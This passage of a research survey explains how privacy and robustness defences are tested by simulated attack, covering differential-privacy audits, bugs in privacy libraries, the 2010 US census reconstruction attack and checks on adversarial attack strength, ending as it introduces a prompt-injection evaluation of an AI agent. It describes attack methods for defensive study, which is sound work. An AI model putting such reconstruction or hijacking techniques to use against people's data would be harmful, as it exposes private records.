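The study covers one type of tokenizer and tests for whole websites, which contain far more text than one patient's record. Jain and colleagues didn't test a tokenizer built with differential privacy. AUC is also the kind of average that Carlini and colleagues warn against, and here it ranks two attacks differently from the true positive rate. With rare tokens removed, the new attack had a higher AUC than an older one that counts distinctive tokens. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the new attack found only about 13% to 16% of member sites, while the older one found between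 22% and 31%.

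## Testing a differential privacy guarantee by attack

Unlike the other defences in that comparison, DP-SGD comes with a proof about the finished model that covers every possible attack. Simulated attacks are still useful because the proof is about the algorithm, and the code a hospital runs may not implement it correctly. The guarantee also sets a numerical limit on how well any attack can do, so a single attack that exceeds the limit is enough to refute the guarantee.

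### What the guarantee promises

Differential privacy compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one of them also contains a certain person's record. Training involves randomness, so a training method *M* can produce many different models from the same data, some more likely than others. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible outputs,

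P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped.

Differential privacy guarantees that including one person's record in the training data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance δ, often 0.00001. Suppose a model trained without a certain patient's record has a 1% chance of showing a telltale behaviour. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, training with the record can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee would allow the chance to rise from 1% to 100%.

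DP-SGD achieves this by changing each training step in two ways. The computer works out a separate gradient for each record in a random batch and clips it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit *C* to length *C*. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The computer then adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total:

sum over the batch of *g*<sub>*i*</sub> · min(1, *C*/‖*g*<sub>*i*</sub>‖) + noise with standard deviation *σC*.

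Clipping ensures that no record can move the sum by more than *C*. This maximum is called the sensitivity, and the noise must be proportional to it. Each training step leaks a little information, so a program called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε for all the steps.

### From an attack to a lower bound

A tester can turn the definition into a test by letting *S* be the set of models for which a membership attack answers "member". The probability of landing in *S* is the attack's true positive rate (TPR) if the record was in the data, and its false positive rate (FPR) if it wasn't. The guarantee therefore implies that, for any attack,

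TPR ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · FPR + δ, and so ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

These rates describe one record over many training runs, not many records in one model. Suppose a tester trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the attack classifies the record as a member in 400 of the first group and 10 of the second. If δ is ignored, the estimate of ε is ln(0.4/0.01) = ln 40, or about 3.7.

Some of that could be luck, so the tester replaces both rates with cautious limits. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on a proportion, gives a TPR of at least 0.3695 and an FPR of at most 0.0183, with 95% confidence in each interval. The lower bound on ε is then ln(0.3695/0.0183), or about 3.0. This contradicts a claimed ε of 2. It is consistent with a claimed ε of 8 but doesn't prove that claim.

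This test could never have refuted a claim of 8. A perfect attack, with 1,000 hits and no false alarms, would only give a lower bound of about 5.6, because 1,000 runs can't rule out a false positive rate of 0.37%. Even with a perfect attack, refuting a claim of 8 would take about 11,000 runs of each kind.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) write that the two major goals of such tests, usually called privacy audits, are to check a claimed guarantee and to estimate how much a method really leaks. They also write that a failed attack can assure programmers, at some level of confidence, that the guarantee holds. This overstates what a failed attack shows, because the confidence level accounts for random variation between runs but not for the possibility that a stronger attack or a more exposed record would have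 revealed a violation.

### Why a proved method still needs attacking

Programmers can make mistakes when they turn an algorithm into code. The privacy proof may also rest on an assumption that doesn't hold in use, such as one about how the program picks its batches or whether the number of records is public. Even a correct proof may be loose, giving an ε far above the actual privacy loss, so the designers add more noise than they need.

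Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues found a coding mistake in Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD (*Debugging Differential Privacy*, 2022). Its designers had reported 98.9% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits with an ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the previous state of the art. At that ε, no attack's true positive rate can exceed about 1.23 times its false positive rate, neglecting δ.

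The testers trained 100,000 models on the standard 60,000 digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one deliberately mislabelled image. They then used the basic loss-threshold attack to guess which models had trained on the extra image. It correctly identified 4,922 of the models that had and wrongly flagged 174 of those that hadn't. Its true positive rate was therefore 28 times its false positive rate, although it missed 95% of the models trained on the image and was a poor attack by most standards. After allowing for chance, the testers concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

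The researchers chose the image by trying 25 candidates and the threshold by trying many values. Picking the best of many tries makes an attack look better than it is, so they threw away all the models from those trials and trained new ones for the final count. They admit that using 200,000 models was absurd. About 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claimed ε of 0.21 with 99% confidence, and training them would take roughly eight hours on one graphics processor.

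The mistake was in the sensitivity. The code averaged the loss over each batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's gradient by 4,096, and then clipped the gradients. One image could therefore still move the result by the full clipping limit. But the code set the sensitivity as if clipping came before the division, which made both the sensitivity and the noise 4,096 times too low. The designers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise. With the correct amount of noise, the model was much less accurate.

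Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar bugs. They suggest checking, without an attack, that the batch's total gradient is never longer than the batch size times the claimed sensitivity. The faulty code failed this check.

### Auditing the libraries

An attack on the finished model can show that something is wrong, but the tester still has to find the bug. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that examines the program as it runs. The tool runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every routine that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, replacing the noise routines' outputs with the recorded ones. Any difference that remains outside those routines must have come from the private data. The tool also compares the inputs to each noise routine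 in the two runs. If they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the noise is too small.

The researchers applied it to 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. Several came from incorrect sensitivities. A routine in SmartNoise SDK removed extreme values from the data but then used the original data in its calculation, so one outlier could have an unlimited effect on the result. Diffprivlib's linear regression calculated a sensitivity from the lower end of a variable's range and ignored the upper end. If the lower end is zero, the calculated sensitivity can also be zero, in which case no noise is added.

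Other leaks came from parts of the program that nobody had thought of as releasing information. Diffprivlib's logistic regression took its list of possible answers from the training data. If a hospital used it to predict diagnoses, and only one patient had a certain rare disease, that disease would be on the list only if the patient's record was in the data, however much noise was added during training.

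There were accounting mistakes too. A program from MOSTLY AI could run two noisy calculations on the same column, each using the full privacy budget, and count only one, so the real ε for that column was then twice the reported one. A bug in SmartNoise SQL made the privacy accountant report a larger ε than necessary, which did not harm privacy.

The tool found no violations in several other libraries, including JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy. Cebere and colleagues caution that this result is limited, because they tested only certain pairs of datasets and certain paths through each program. They also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the number of bugs found per library is a poor guide to which library is safest. Still, people use these libraries because they don't want to write the mathematics themselves, and many of the bugs were in ordinary data handling, which a proof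 about noise doesn't cover.

### A dispute about dividing by the batch size

A finding about Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, has grown into a wider argument. DP-SGD programs usually divide the noisy sum of gradients by a batch size before updating the model. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the usual privacy proof covers only the undivided sum.

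Dividing by a fixed number is harmless, since anyone could do the same to a published result. But many programs divide by the expected batch size, the number of records *N* times the sampling rate *q*. Adding one patient changes the divisor from *Nq* to (*N* + 1)*q*, which makes the noise on every weight slightly smaller. An attacker who can measure the size of the noise learns whether the extra patient is there, and can take one measurement from each weight, or a million from a model with a million weights.

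The researchers audited four published DP-SGD methods on real images, and all four leaked more than their claimed guarantees allowed. But the audits compared datasets of four and five images over a single training step, where the extra image shrinks the noise by a fifth. With 60,000 records, it would shrink the noise by less than 0.002%. Auditing datasets of that size was impractical, so the researchers relied on theory. For the three methods that divide by the expected batch size, the theory still gave a noticeably weaker guarantee than claimed. This shows that the usual proof doesn't apply, but not quite that an attacker could exploit the gap, because when *q* is below 1 the analysis gives the attacker extra information about which records are in each batch.

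A rough calculation suggests that the effect is tiny in a single step but might grow over many. It assumes the largest model in the paper, with about 1.5 million weights, and 60,000 records. An attacker who knew everything except whether one record was present, and who measured only the noise, would guess right about 50.6% of the time after one step. After 1,000 steps, an attacker who saw every one of them would guess right about two thirds of the time.

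Recent versions of Opacus round the divisor down to a whole number. For most pairs of datasets that differ by one record, the divisor is therefore the same and the usual guarantee holds. But with *q* = 0.005, adding one record to a dataset of 59,999 raises the divisor from 299 to 300. Cebere and colleagues had found excess leakage in Opacus only for small datasets. Wang and colleagues reply that it can also be serious for large ones if the extra record raises the divisor to the next whole number.

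The mathematical point seems right, but it applies to DP-SGD only when the divisor depends on the number of records, because the attacker is detecting the size of the dataset. A designer can fix the problem by choosing the divisor without counting the records. The problem also disappears under the other common definition of differential privacy, in which neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record and the total is public. A hospital that buys a "differentially private" model should ask which definition the ε refers to.

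### Auditing with a single training run

Training thousands of models is feasible for handwritten digits but not for a large language model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced many runs with many canaries. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains one model, and then guesses the results of the coin tosses, skipping any canary that is too hard to call. If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the chance of guessing any one toss correctly to

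e<sup>ε</sup> / (e<sup>ε</sup> + 1),

which is 73% for ε = 1. If the auditor makes 500 guesses and 450 are right, ε is at least 1.9 or so, with 95% confidence.

All the guesses depend on the same model, but the usual statistics require independent trials. Steinke and colleagues proved that, despite this dependence, getting a given number of guesses right is no more likely than with independent guesses at the maximum rate, apart from a term that depends on δ. They tested DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of at most 4, and their audit gave a lower bound on ε of 1.8. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

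The gap between 1.8 and 4 could come from a loose proof or a loose audit. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the audit is at least partly responsible, because its lower bounds are too low even for simple noise-adding algorithms whose exact leakage is known. Many different algorithms satisfy the same ε and δ, and the earlier analysis had to allow for the worst of them. Xiang and colleagues instead use the whole curve of error rates that an algorithm permits. They also account for the auditor keeping only the most confident guesses, which are more likely to be right. With the same guesses, their method gives higher lower bounds, which came close to the true values in their tests.

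Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the canaries' scores directly instead of turning them into "in" or "out" guesses, which discard information about how strong the evidence was. They fit one bell curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to the rest, then calculate ε from the two curves. They tested this on correct DP-SGD code and on three versions with planted bugs, all with a claimed ε of 8. The table compares their lower bounds with those from Steinke and colleagues' method and a later one by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri. An audit catches a bug if its lower bound is above 8.

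| Code | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as accounted for | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Sampling rate twice the accounted rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The oldest method missed all three bugs, including one that nearly tripled ε. A designer who ran only that audit would have seen a safe-looking result of 5.5 and released the model. The newest method caught all three, but it relies on the scores following bell curves. The planted bugs changed the position and width of the curves but not their shape. A more unusual bug might change the shape too, and the calculated bound might then be invalid.

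### Seeing only the final model

These results come from white-box audits, in which the auditor sees every update during training. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees them too, though companies rarely release more than the final model. An auditor with only the final model can still measure, for example, how much training reduced the loss on each canary, but has much less information and will usually get a weaker lower bound on the privacy loss.

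The lower figure from auditing only the final model may mean that keeping the intermediate models secret adds privacy, or that the attack was weak, and the audit alone can't show which. Xiang and colleagues cite work with specially designed canaries in which hiding the intermediate models didn't improve the guarantee. A designer who reduces the noise because a final-model audit gave a low figure is therefore relying on nobody finding a stronger attack.

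White-box audits can also miss bugs. The strongest canaries are artificial gradients, zero for every weight but one, which the auditor inserts directly into the training step. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, a 2023 paper, describes a method that gives close estimates with only about twice the usual computation, but Annamalai and colleagues warn that audits which are both efficient and close tend to need heavy changes to the program, and may miss bugs as a result. An artificial gradient, for example, never passes through the code that loads and cleans the data. It would have missed the SmartNoise mistake, where the program cleaned the records and then used the uncleaned ones, while an extreme record put in at the start could have exposed it.

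## Testing anonymised data before it is released

An organisation can leak personal records by publishing statistics, even when no model is involved. It can't repair the leak afterwards, because people will already have copied the tables. The US Census Bureau learned of this risk by simulating an attack on its 2010 census after it had published the results. This was too late to protect the 2010 data, but it led the Bureau to replace its protection system before the 2020 census. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account.

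US law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. For the 2010 census, it swapped the records of some households with those of households elsewhere, then published counts. Many counts covered a single census block, the smallest area on its maps, and some blocks have only one resident. The Bureau was much stricter with individual records, releasing only a 10% sample and identifying no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Treating counts less strictly than records makes sense only if nobody can reconstruct the records from the counts.

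### Reconstruction and re-identification in a small block

Suppose a block has four residents, and the Bureau publishes three tables about it.

| Table | Counts |
|---|---|
| Sex and age | one boy of 10, one man of 40–44, one woman of 40–44, one woman of 70–74 |
| Race, all residents | three White, one Asian |
| Race, adults only | three White |

No table gives the boy's race, but an attacker can work it out by treating the tables as equations. Let each *a* be 1 if that person is Asian and 0 if not. The second and third tables then say

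*a*<sub>boy</sub> + *a*<sub>man</sub> + *a*<sub>younger woman</sub> + *a*<sub>older woman</sub> = 1

*a*<sub>man</sub> + *a*<sub>younger woman</sub> + *a*<sub>older woman</sub> = 0.

Subtracting the second from the first gives *a*<sub>boy</sub> = 1. The attacker now has a complete record for each resident, without names. This step is called reconstruction.

The attacker then matches those records to named people, which is called re-identification. If a marketing list shows a 10-year-old boy called Sam at an address in the block, the attacker learns that Sam is Asian.

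If Sam's family had left him off the census form, the tables would show three White residents, and an attacker who guessed Sam's race from his neighbours would guess wrong. Sam's own record therefore revealed his race. The attacker also learns that the older woman is White, but would probably have guessed that from the other two adults even without her record.

Abowd and colleagues used race and ethnicity only as an example. Many people wouldn't mind a stranger learning their race, but the researchers point out that similar attacks might reveal that a child is adopted, that an older person lives alone or that a household has more people than its lease allows.

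### The attack on the 2010 census

The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables published from the 2010 census. Those 34 sets contained about 5 billion of the more than 150 billion statistics published. The researchers used a standard optimisation program to search for records that fitted the tables. Each record gave a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not).

Sometimes several sets of records fit the same tables, so the attacker can't be sure which is right. The researchers therefore calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible, apart from exact ages within narrow age groups. An attacker could do the same calculation from the published tables and know that these records were exact copies of the Bureau's confidential file. Adding more tables can only increase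 the number of people in such blocks. When the researchers left out two of the 34 sets of tables, the number fell to 83 million.

The confidential file already included the swaps, so an exact copy could still be wrong about a particular person. Even so, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched people's real answers when the researchers compared age groups, and 46.6% matched when they compared exact ages. An age group is often enough to single someone out in a small block.

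The researchers tried re-identification with two lists of names, addresses, sexes and ages. One combined data that the Bureau had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011. Only 37% of its entries matched a census response on person, block, sex and age group. The other list came from the census responses themselves and represented an attacker with excellent information.

With the commercial list, the attack inferred a race and ethnicity for 166 million people and was right about 68 million of them, a precision of 41.2%. With the accurate list, it was right about 208.5 million out of 267.8 million, a precision of 77.9%.

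### How much an attacker could have guessed

These totals include everything the attacker could have guessed. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) made this objection to an earlier account of the attack in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real person in the same block on age, sex, race and ethnicity, but it hadn't compared this with a null model, an estimate of how many matches would occur by chance.

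Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes and filled them with people of random age and sex. A random combination of age and sex matched somebody in a block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, less than six percentage points below the Bureau's match rate. They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was higher in large blocks, where chance matches are more likely, although reconstruction should work best in small ones.

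Ruggles and Van Riper's calculation overstates how well random guessing works. If a block has one woman aged 40, any number of random 40-year-old women would count as matches for her. Abowd and colleagues allow each real person to be matched only once. Ruggles and Van Riper also found that in blocks with fewer than ten people, random guessing got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's attack had matched all four characteristics in just over 20% of cases.

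Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, guessed people's race and ethnicity from a version of the 2010 census results that the Bureau had released with the protections of its 2020 system. That system adds random noise to the counts to achieve differential privacy. Francis assumed that everyone in a block shared its most common race and ethnicity. These guesses were right 75% of the time and covered 98% of people. The Bureau's attack on the original release had the same precision but covered only 85% of people, and it required the attacker to know each person's age and sex as well as their address.

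Francis concludes that the Bureau was using a bad measure of privacy, because simple guessing on data it considered safe scored as well as the attack that had alarmed it. He doesn't conclude that the new system leaks, since guessing from a majority only reveals what a neighbourhood is like, which the Bureau wants people to be able to learn.

The figures in the 2025 paper support both criticisms for the whole population. The table shows the precision of the attack and of two kinds of guess, first for everyone and then for the people most exposed to the attack.

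| How the attacker infers race and ethnicity | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, accurate list | Most exposed, commercial list | Most exposed, accurate list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| The block's most common answer | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's answers | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

With the commercial list, an attacker would have done better across the whole population by ignoring the reconstruction and guessing that each person matched their block's majority. But that guess fails for people who differ from their neighbours, like Sam. The roughly 3.4 million "most exposed" people in the table differed from their block's majority and lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction, where they were the only resident of their sex and age group. For them, the reconstruction was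 about as accurate as the Bureau's confidential file would have been.

The majority guess was almost bound to fail for this group, because the researchers chose people who weren't in the majority. The proportional guess is a fairer comparison, though it still overstates how well guessing works. If one of a block's five residents is Asian, a proportional guess is right about her one time in five, but it would never be right if the tables didn't count her.

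The 95% figure also has limits. With the accurate list, the attack made inferences about 2.4 million of the 3.4 million people, and 2.3 million of those inferences were correct. With the commercial list, the figure covers only entries that had the right person in the right block, and a real attacker couldn't easily tell which entries those were. The researchers also used people's confidential answers to pick out the group. An attacker could instead look for unusual people in the reconstructed records, but some of those records would belong to households that the Bureau had swapped in from elsewhere.

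None of this brings the 95% figure close to 20%. The problem also extended beyond the most exposed group. Nearly 24 million people lived in blocks with fewer than 100 residents and differed from their block's majority. The attack's precision for them was above 50%, at least 32 percentage points better than proportional guessing.

The critics were therefore right that the national match rates didn't demonstrate a leak, although there was one, as the Bureau said. Testers need to compare an attack's results with what the attacker could have inferred without the person's data. Ideally, they would remove one person's record, produce the tables again, repeat the attack and see how much worse it did for that person. Abowd and colleagues couldn't do this for a whole country, so they used the two kinds of guess. An organisation with a small dataset could do it exactly, at least for the people who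 look most exposed.

### The same attack on the possible replacements

Abowd and colleagues also repeated the attack after protecting the 2010 answers in three other ways: swapping 5% of homes, swapping 50%, and using the 2020 system. The results below are for the 3.4 million most exposed people and the accurate list.

| Protection | People the attack made an inference about | Correct |
|---|---|---|
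| Original 2010 release | 2.4 million | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3.2 million | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 2.0 million | 77.9% |
| Differential privacy (2020 system) | 0.7 million | 21.8% |

Swapping 5% of homes protected these people less than the original release had, probably because the original swapping concentrated on unusual households. When 50% were swapped, the attacker was still correct about three times in four, and most statistics were far less accurate than under the 2020 system. Only differential privacy reduced the attacker's accuracy to roughly that of proportional guessing.

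That last result needs some caution because the researchers had built the attack for the old system. The attack matches people on sex and age group, which the new system deliberately makes unreliable. An attacker who allowed for the noise might do better, up to the limit set by ε.

The researchers rejected suppression, or leaving out risky figures, mainly because it would have removed too much. Under the 1980 census rules, the Bureau would have had to withhold up to 87.7% of the block-level tables used for drawing voting districts. Officials need counts for individual blocks because nobody knows the new boundaries when the Bureau publishes the data. The 1980 rules also didn't guarantee protection. If a table hides the number of Asian residents but gives the total and every other group, a reader can find the missing number by subtraction. To prevent this, the Bureau would have to hide more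 figures.

### A more sensitive secret

Ruggles and Van Riper doubted that anyone would bother with such an attack, since the census asks only a few basic questions and the answers aren't very sensitive. Steed, Qing and Wu (2024), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Public Statistics to Residents of Subsidized Housing*, studied a case where the answers could be sensitive. Some tenants leave children or other relatives off the census form because they fear eviction for having too many people in their home.

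The researchers combined the 2010 census tables with figures on bedrooms from the US housing department. For each of 10,224 blocks with subsidised housing, a program tried to assign households to homes with no more than two people per bedroom. In 1,004 blocks this was impossible, so according to the published figures at least one household must have been over the limit. Of these blocks, 62 had fewer than 15 subsidised households to check.

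Finding the household was harder. In most blocks, the tables also fitted a completely different set of records. Using only a few simple characteristics, the researchers found 170 households that were over the limit, unique in their block, and in a block where only one set of records fitted the tables. They acknowledge that a landlord might find it easier to use security cameras.

They then tested two kinds of protection on synthetic data, where they knew the right answers. Random swapping hardly reduced the attack's precision, while differential privacy reduced it to that of a baseline guess made from the Bureau's public sample of records. The study targeted a different secret from the Bureau's tests and included a baseline from the start, and its results agree with the Bureau's. It also shows why a tester should include other organisations' data in the threat model, since neither the census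 tables nor the housing figures alone would have revealed the overcrowding.

### The ban on noise

The Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that binds the Bureau, prohibited adding random noise to any of its statistical products. The preferred method is now coarsening, such as rounding numbers or grouping ages, with suppression as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. The order therefore rules out both the system that failed the attack and the one that replaced it. Published data, including the 2020 results, will not change.

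The Bureau says noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. It also says the permitted methods can reduce the detail published, especially for small places and small groups. Abowd, formerly the Bureau's chief scientist, said in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that the plans for the 2030 redistricting data would have to be completely redesigned.

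Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, argues that coarsening can also leak. Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. Suppose every published employment figure combines two businesses, so that none appears alone. With invented numbers, the figures might be:

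- both South Bend businesses: 28
- both breweries: 32
- both publicly owned businesses: 20

The last two figures add up to 52, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and the South Bend brewery and bottler once each. Subtracting the 28 employees of the South Bend businesses leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. Grouping the businesses therefore didn't prevent reconstruction. Rounding wouldn't necessarily prevent it either, because it turns each equation into a range, and the optimisation programs used in these attacks can work with ranges too.

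The order doesn't limit how successful an attack may be, or require a simulated attack before publication. The Bureau plans to release demonstration data for public comment in mid-2027. Outsiders could then attack the new method about three years before the census that will use it.

### Regulators' tests and attack contests

Other organisations also need to know what kind of attacker to simulate. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who starts with no special knowledge but wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder can search the internet and public records and ask people questions, but isn't normally expected to have specialist skills or to commit a crime. Such a person might not manage a national reconstruction, but could do a small one by hand. Abowd and colleagues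 reconstructed the record of a South Dakota block's only resident by reading three tables.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, issued an opinion saying that AI models trained on personal data aren't automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting a person's data from it, or of obtaining that data through queries, must be insignificant, allowing for all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board didn't set a numerical threshold for this chance, but it expects developers to document how they tested the model against attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction.

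In the 2025 VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge, separate teams attacked speech anonymisers, which alter a recording to hide who is speaking while keeping the words clear. Each team built a program to judge whether two recordings came from the same person. The organisers measured each program's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is equally likely to accept a false match and reject a true one. Random guessing would score 50%, so a good anonymiser keeps the rate close to that.

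The best teams cut the equal error rate by 25% to 44% compared with the organisers' own attack, so the organisers' attack had made the anonymisers look safer than they were. A 25% cut, for example, would take an anonymiser's equal error rate from 40% to 30%.

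## Checking that the simulated attack was strong enough

When an attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack is weak, and the attack success rate doesn't show which. The organisers of the speech contest learned that their attack was weak when other teams built better ones. Designers working alone need to spot a weak attack before somebody else breaks the defence.

A tester can show that an attack was too weak to support the designers' claim without first finding a better one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a defence to a theorem and the test of it to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to a mistake in it, without showing that the theorem is false. If the attack was too weak, the defence may still be strong, but nobody has a good reason to believe that yet.

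### Results that can't be right

Some attacks should always do at least as well as others, so testers can compare their success rates and look for any that do worse than they should. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the success rate should reach 100%. If it stops at 80%, the search has missed successful attacks that must exist for the other 20% of images. The table gives this check and others from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues.

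| Check | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on changes | Success reaches 100% | The attack gets stuck or has a bug |
| Raise the limit gradually | Success never falls | The search is unreliable |
| Compare white-box with black-box attacks | White-box does at least as well | The defence hides useful gradients |
| Compare many steps with a single step | Many steps do at least as well | The steps are too large, or the gradient misleads |
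| Double the number of steps | Success stays the same | If it rises, the attack was stopping too early |
| Try 10,000 or more random changes per image | Random changes do worse than the attack | The attack misses easy weaknesses |
| Attack the model without its defence | Success is high | Something other than the defence is blocking the attack |

Testers should compare attacks image by image as well as on average. Suppose a white-box attack succeeds on 60% of images and a black-box attack on 50%. The white-box attack has the higher rate, as expected, but it still needs improving if the black-box attack succeeded on many images that the white-box attack missed. For a defence that adds randomness, testers can first fix the random choices and confirm that the attack succeeds, then restore the randomness.

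The last check in the table also works for language models. It would have ruled out the fixed attack that failed even against the undefended GPT-5 Mini.

Passing all these checks does little to show that the attack was strong enough, because a tester who uses only weak attacks can still get results in the expected order. Carlini and colleagues describe their list as neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn testers not to follow it mindlessly.

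### Planting a weakness

Zimmermann and colleagues build a weakness into the model and check whether the attack finds it. They start with one image and make altered copies, some well within the limit on changes and at least one right at the limit. They then replace the defended network's last layer with a new one, trained to put the original and the slightly altered copies in one class and the copies at the limit in another. If the new layer separates the two classes perfectly, each copy at the limit is a valid adversarial example for the attack to find. They run the defence designers' own attack on the modified model and repeat the process for many images. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of them.

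The researchers applied the test to 13 published defences, all of which could be broken by stronger attacks. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of them. In one case, the attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. The researchers found in the code that some of the model's internal averages kept changing during the attack, so the attack was working against a model that kept changing. They froze the averages and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the planted weakness every time, and the original defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

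Defences with a detector need a second version of the test, because an attack that ignores the detector might still find the planted weakness. In the second version, the attack has to find an altered image that the detector does flag. An attack that accounts for the detector should succeed at both versions. One defence's original attack scored 26% on the first version and 63% on the second. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99%, and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

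Two flawed tests passed when they should have failed. In one, the designers had set the attack to move each image away from the model's answer instead of the correct one, so on images the model already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test can't detect this, because the modified model always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random changes were enough more than 75% of the time.

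Testers can make the artificial weakness harder to find, but if it is too well hidden, even a good attack will fail. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with a very hard test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random search. The comparison matters most, because almost any attack will pass if the test is easy enough. Even a clear pass shows only that the attack can find one artificial weakness, and the defence's real weaknesses may be harder to find.

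### Finding out why an attack failed

Testing an attack on a planted weakness can show that the attack is weak, but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists six measurable signs of failure in gradient attacks, with a remedy for each.

| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Replace the troublesome operation when computing the gradient |
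| The model's error varies by 10% or more, on average, at random points very near the image | Average the gradient over many such points |
| The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later point that fails | Keep the best point found |
| The attack was still making noticeable progress in its last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The attack beats a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
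| The attack fails even with no limit on changes | Change the goal that the attack is pursuing |

"Indicators of Attack Failure" recommends checking the first two of its six signs of a failed attack on a few images before the full run, because either problem would make the run useless. The next three are checked after the run, and the last if the attack is still failing. The third sign points to a programming mistake that affected the standard gradient attack in the four most widely used Python libraries for making adversarial examples.

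These remedies can greatly reduce a defence's measured accuracy. One defence's accuracy dropped from 48% to 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of the 10 its designers had used. Pintor and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the k-Winners-Take-All defence from 67% to 9%, but two of the signs of a weak attack remained. Tramèr and colleagues had already built a stronger attack on this defence, so the signs were correct.

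Pintor and colleagues also tested six more recent defences with a strong automatic attack. For each defence, the attack failed on at least two of ten images even with no limit on how much it could change them. That makes the measured accuracies, between 47% and 90%, hard to trust. They may be too high, but the researchers didn't build better attacks to check. A defence that shows none of the six signs may also still not be robust.

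### New attacks on a resistant assistant

Several of these checks are hard to apply to language models. Testers rarely limit how much an attacker may change a text, so there is often no limit to remove. Many companies also don't let outsiders compute their models' gradients. Testers can still vary how hard the attacker tries.

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes how it checked the strength of its simulated attacks. It tested an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that was among the best at resisting prompt injection. The testers used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The strongest attack they already had succeeded 11% of the time.

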